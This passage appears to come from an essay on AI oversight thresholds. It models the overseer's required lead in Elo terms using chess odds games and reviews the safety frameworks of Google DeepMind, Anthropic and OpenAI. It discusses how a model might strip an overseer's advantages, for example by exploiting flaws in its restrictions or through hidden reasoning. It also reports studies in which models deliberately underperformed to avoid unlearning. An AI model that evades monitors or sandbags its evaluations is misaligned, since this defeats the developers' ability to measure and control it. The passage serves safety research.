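It's also hard to confirm that an overseer has the lead. A developer who sees one failure in 100 test games would calculate a lead of about 800 points, but the result is compatible with anything from about 500 to 1,440. Showing directly that the failure rate is below 1% takes about 300 games without a failure, and showing that it is below 0.1% takes about 3,000. The developer could play fewer games by testing both sides against opponents of intermediate strength and adding up the rating gaps. This method assumes that odds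 multiply as they do in the Elo model, and KataGo's losses to a program that amateurs can beat are a reason to doubt that assumption.

### What a head start is worth

Overseers have advantages that don't depend on planning ability, so a model that plans much better than they do may still fail to get past them. They may be able to read the model's reasoning and the full record of its work. They can restore a system to an earlier state, and rerun a test on a model that doesn't remember the last one. They can also refuse a request without giving a reason.

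Chess offers a way to express such advantages in rating points. The best chess programs, called engines, have long been too strong for any human in an even game, so organisers sometimes arrange matches at odds, in which the engine starts without a piece or gives up some other advantage. In 2016 the American grandmaster Hikaru Nakamura played four games against the engine Komodo with a different small head start each time, such as an extra pawn or several free moves, and lost 2½–1½. In 2020 the Australian grandmaster David Smerdon beat Komodo 5–1 with an extra knight.

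A 5–1 score corresponds to a lead of about 280 rating points. Smerdon was rated roughly 900 points below Komodo, so the knight appears to have been worth nearly 1,200 points to him, enough to outweigh the large difference in skill. But six games are compatible with a value anywhere from about 800 to 1,850 points, and the 900-point gap is itself uncertain because engines get their ratings mainly by playing other engines.

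The same piece is worth less to a weaker player. Larry Kaufman, a grandmaster who helped to develop Komodo, has estimated that a knight is worth around 1,000 rating points to a player about as strong as an international master, the title below grandmaster. When he gave students a knight, he broke even with those about 600 points below him. Weak players make so many mistakes that they soon lose the extra piece. Similarly, complete records of a model's work do little to help a reviewer who can't read code.

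The value also depends on how the stronger side has prepared. More recent versions of another engine, Leela Chess Zero, were trained to play without a piece and have beaten grandmasters in fast games despite starting without a knight. Similarly, a developer who measured how much a head start helps an overseer against ordinary models could overestimate how much it would help against a model trained against that kind of overseer.

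If *O* is the overseer's planning ability, *H* its head start and *R* the lead it needs, all in rating points, the model's rating should be no higher than

*O* + *H* − *R*.

With a required lead of 800 points, an overseer with a 400-point head start can safely check only models at least 400 points below it. With a 1,000-point head start, it can safely check models up to 200 points above it. The limit equals the overseer's own ability only when the head start equals the required lead.

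Developers could measure parts of the head start by testing the overseer with and without them. Suppose a monitor stops 60% of attempts when it sees only a model's actions and 94% when it can also read the model's reasoning. By the Elo formula, reading the reasoning is worth about 400 points. If the overseer has the same access in the test as in its real work, its measured rating already includes the head start, so adding it again would count it twice.

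The comparison with chess fails because an engine can't take back its missing knight, but an overseer can lose an advantage. A model may be able to remove it by finding a flaw in the software that restricts the model, and a developer may give it up by letting the model remember earlier tasks or connecting it to the company's bank account. Switching to designs with hidden reasoning would remove the 400 points in the last example. Chess players can also see the whole board, whereas an overseer may not know that a contest has begun.

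### Why a score may be too low

A model can score below its real ability if its testers don't do enough elicitation, which means drawing out that ability through better prompts, tools, longer thinking time or extra training. For example, a developer who tested only GPT-5.5 would have seriously underestimated how well the same model could attack after the training that produced GPT-Red.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) addresses this problem. The company aims to test models with the supporting software and computing power that people are likely to use with them. It says tests must be conservative because others may put much more effort into eliciting a dangerous ability than the company put into its risk assessment. It makes an exception for the ability to do AI research. The company doesn't expect anyone else to put much more effort into eliciting that ability than it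 does, so it may rely partly on how much models have sped up its own work.

No such shortcut exists for planning against an overseer, since a developer doesn't normally ask its models to do that at work. Test conditions also differ from deployment. A test may last an hour, while a deployed model may have months, tools the testers didn't think of, and help from other models.

A model may also deliberately score below its ability. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception, gave models a question-answering task in which doing well would lead to "unlearning", meaning training to remove the ability they had shown. Apollo's *More capable models are better at in-context scheming* reports that several models underperformed to avoid this, although nobody had given them a goal to pursue. This shows that such behaviour can occur in a staged test, but not how common it is in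 real evaluations.

If a model may be holding back, its score is only a lower bound on its ability. Luck or cheating can raise a score above the model's ability, but evaluators can check for both by repeating the test and inspecting the records. A score above the warning line is therefore good reason to stop relying on a technique by itself, but a score below it is reassuring only if there is separate evidence that the model was trying.

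This weakens one of the more promising ways to show that a model is safe. In *Evaluating Frontier Models for Stealth and Situational Awareness*, Phuong, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026) propose five tests of stealth and eleven of situational awareness. Stealth is the ability to reason about oversight and get round it, and situational awareness is the ability to reason about oneself and one's surroundings. They argue that a model would need both to cause severe harm by scheming, meaning the covert pursuit of aims its developer didn't intend, and conclude that a model that fails the tests is "almost certainly incapable" of causing such harm. They found no concerning level of either ability in the models they tested, which included Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o, but these models are now well behind the strongest.

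The argument is sound if the model is trying to pass, but a model that fails on purpose gets the same score and may have the abilities the tests are meant to detect. Phuong and colleagues could reply that faking failure takes some stealth and situational awareness, so a truly incapable model couldn't do it. But an evaluator who sees only the failure can't tell whether it was faked. Giving wrong answers also takes little skill, although choosing errors that look natural takes more.

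### Detecting underperformance

In Taylor and colleagues' 2025 auditing games, the auditors did no better than guessing at which models were deliberately underperforming. The researchers had more success recovering the hidden ability. Further training on the task restored the underperforming models' full scores, even with just one correct example. The same training also improved some honest models, so a rise in score didn't prove that a model had been underperforming on purpose. A developer setting a threshold can accept this ambiguity, because it needs to know how well a model can plan, not whether the earlier low score was deliberate.

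Planning is a harder case because training of this kind requires correct answers. Computers have worked out the best play for some of GENSTRAT's card games, but nobody knows the best way to evade a company's monitoring. Developers could instead reward a model for winning, but if the model deliberately avoided good moves during training as well as testing, there would be few wins to reinforce. A test on small solved games would help only if skill at them carries over to evading monitoring.

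Anthropic's 2026 audits of saboteur models went better, but the researchers hadn't trained those models to hide. Evaluators can also read a model's reasoning for signs that it plans to fail, as Claude 3.7 briefly planned to on a biology test, but this works only as long as models write such plans down. Developers' reports now routinely cover the problem. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), for example, has a separate section on test awareness and deliberate underperformance in its assessment of chemical, biological and nuclear risks. But neither Taylor and colleagues' games nor Anthropic's audits involved enough models to estimate how often evaluators would catch one that was holding back, so a developer can't yet correct a score for possible underperformance.

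### Building a safety margin

A developer should set the warning line some way below the highest rating the overseer can handle, because testing may not elicit the model's full ability, the model may improve before the next test, and the ratings have measurement error. All the numbers in this example are invented.

| Step | Rating points |
|---|---|
| Overseer's rating, with the access it has in real work | 2,400 |
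| Lead needed to keep failures at 1% | −800 |
| Highest safe rating for the model | 1,600 |
| Allowance for weak elicitation | −150 |
| Allowance for three months' growth at 40 points a month | −120 |
| Allowance for measurement error | −60 |
| Warning line | 1,270 |

Suppose the model scores 1,400. The overseer then leads by 1,000 points, and the Elo formula gives a failure rate of about 0.3%, which is within the limit. But if all three allowances turn out to be needed, the model's real rating will reach 1,730 before the next test. The lead will then be 670 points and the failure rate about 2%, twice the limit.

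The developer should add the allowances, which gives a total of 330 points. Engineers often combine independent errors in a way that assumes they will partly cancel out, which would reduce the total to about 200. That assumption is wrong here because, although measurement error can go either way, weak elicitation always makes the score too low, and growth usually makes it too low over time.

A developer can also reduce these allowances. Testing every month instead of every three months would cut the allowance for growth from 120 points to 40 and raise the warning line to 1,350. Giving several teams a large budget to improve the model's score would reveal more of the elicitation gap. An old model may also improve if it gets better tools or a longer memory, so the developer should repeat the test after such changes too.

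The table can't include a fixed allowance for deliberate underperformance. The developer can estimate how much poor elicitation lowers the score by improving the elicitation and seeing how much the score rises, but a model that is holding back may be hiding 50 points or 1,000. The margin therefore only makes sense alongside evidence that the model was trying.

Google DeepMind's framework similarly sets "alert thresholds" slightly before the ability levels that most worry the company, to warn that a model may reach such a level before the next full assessment. If progress speeds up and the "safety buffer" becomes too small, the company may test more often or move the alert threshold. It may also update the threshold after a model has crossed it, if it judges that the model is still far from the dangerous level and the risk is acceptable. Such an update could reasonably correct a badly placed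 threshold, but the framework gives no numbers for the buffers, so outsiders can't tell whether the company is correcting a mistake or loosening the threshold for convenience.

### Google DeepMind's levels

Google DeepMind has come closest to writing down a threshold for the kind of ability that defeats oversight. Its *Frontier Safety Framework* (version 3.0, September 2025) described two levels of instrumental reasoning, or reasoning about how to reach a goal. A model reaches Level 1 when it has enough stealth and situational awareness that, without further safeguards, the company "cannot rule out the model significantly undermining human control". For models at this level, the company suggested using an automated system to monitor their written reasoning in high-stakes internal uses.

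A model reaches Level 2 when the company can't detect or rule out that risk even while monitoring the model's relevant outputs. This nearly defines the point at which monitoring stops working. In the framework, the company said only that research into a response was under way. It called both levels illustrative and set no conditions that a model had to meet before release. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), which followed in November, accordingly lists misalignment as an exploratory topic alongside four established areas of risk.

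Version 3.1, from April 2026, turned Level 1 into a formal threshold called the Stealth and Situational Awareness level, with almost the same wording. It belongs to a new group of "tracked" levels, which mark a risk of significant but not severe harm. When a model reaches this level, Google DeepMind commits to periodically assessing the remaining misalignment risk. The assessments also cover high-risk uses inside the company, such as building its security systems or automating AI research. If the risk from internal use is unacceptable, the company will add safeguards, such as monitoring the model's reasoning.

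Before releasing such a model or using it for high-risk internal work, the company must conclude either that its safeguards make the risk acceptable or that the model is very unlikely to have the inclinations that would make it dangerous. It doesn't have to reach either conclusion to develop the model further. The framework requires a safety case only at the higher, "critical" levels, which in this area concern the ability to speed up or automate AI research.

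This is an improvement on a level with no consequences, but it has weaknesses as a warning line for oversight. The framework no longer includes Level 2, so it no longer defines the point at which monitoring fails. The company says it will use early-warning tests to judge how close a model is to the stealth level, but it sets alert thresholds only for the critical levels, so the framework doesn't require it to respond before a model reaches the stealth level. A model can also pass because it is judged to have good intentions, although an ability threshold is useful mainly because nobody has to establish a model's intentions first.

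*Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary by a member of the AI policy research group GovAI, praises the tracked levels for bringing in safeguards before a risk becomes severe. It considers the stealth level arguably the most important of them to get right, but calls its definition notably vague and says it's unclear which tests would show that a model had reached it. The framework names no test, though Phuong and colleagues' sixteen tests are an obvious candidate. The Gemini 4 Argon report includes an assessment against the tracked level, under the heading "Loss of Control".

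### Counterparts at Anthropic and OpenAI

In its published arguments, Anthropic compares new models with ones it has already examined. In a pilot report on the risk of sabotage, Anthropic (2025) made a detailed case about Claude Opus 4, then set out the conditions under which the same case would cover a later model with similar abilities and risks. It found that Claude Opus 4.1 met them. The limit is therefore the last model studied closely, which suits a tried-opponent guarantee well. The limit can drift, however, if each new model only has to be similar to the one before, because small differences can add up.

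The closest counterpart in the August 2026 risk report is its claim about covert capabilities. The GovAI commentary suggests that Google DeepMind follow Anthropic in publishing overall risk reports and committing to outside review under stated conditions. METR's review of the August report shows how useful outside review can be.

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework listed sandbagging and undermining safeguards as research categories, meaning abilities that the company thought might lead to severe harm but for which it hadn't yet set a level that would trigger safeguards. All three companies have recognised that the ability to get past oversight needs watching. Google DeepMind's formal level is the most specific of the three, but even that is a description in words with no test score.

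### Objections to a threshold

Gemini 3 Pro's uneven results at chess, Werewolf and poker suggest that planning against opponents is not a single skill, but GENSTRAT's rankings carried over well to new kinds of game. Both findings are compatible with a threshold for one oversight technique, based on tests that resemble it, but they count against a single threshold for all techniques.

If the skills do differ, averaging several tests would be dangerous, because a model that is poor at bluffing but excellent at finding gaps in a monitoring schedule could use the second skill. The developer should look at the highest score on any test relevant to the overseer's task. This will cause more false alarms. If ten independent tests each have a 5% chance of a false alarm, there is a 40% chance of at least one. Repeating the test that raised the alarm is an easy way to reduce them.

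Another objection is that knowledge and access matter more than planning, as the misconfigured connection in Anthropic's tests suggests. This is partly right, and a planning score should never be a developer's only warning. But access also determines how much a model can achieve by planning. A model rated 1,400 might be acceptable if it can read files but unacceptable if it can send payments. The threshold should specify the permissions it was set for, and the developer should set a new one when those permissions change. A developer who doesn't know what a model can access can't make up for that with a planning score.

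Finally, overseers will have AI assistance too, as benwr was told in a reply about "strategically superhuman" agents. Suppose an overseer scores 1,000 points above the model it oversees and needs a lead of 800, while new versions of the model gain 40 points a month. An overseer that doesn't improve will lose its safe lead in five months. One that gains 30 points a month from its own AI tools will keep it for 20 months, and one that gains 40 will keep it indefinitely. A fixed score is therefore a poor threshold, and developers should measure the lead and retest both the overseer and the model.

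Whether overseers can keep up is an open question. Their assistants have to be trustworthy, which rules out some of the strongest models, and the same improvement in general ability may increase one side's skill more than the other's, as it did in Engels and colleagues' games. A human overseer also has to understand the assistant's advice and act on it. Developers should therefore test the overseer and its tools together, with the time and attention the overseer will have in practice.
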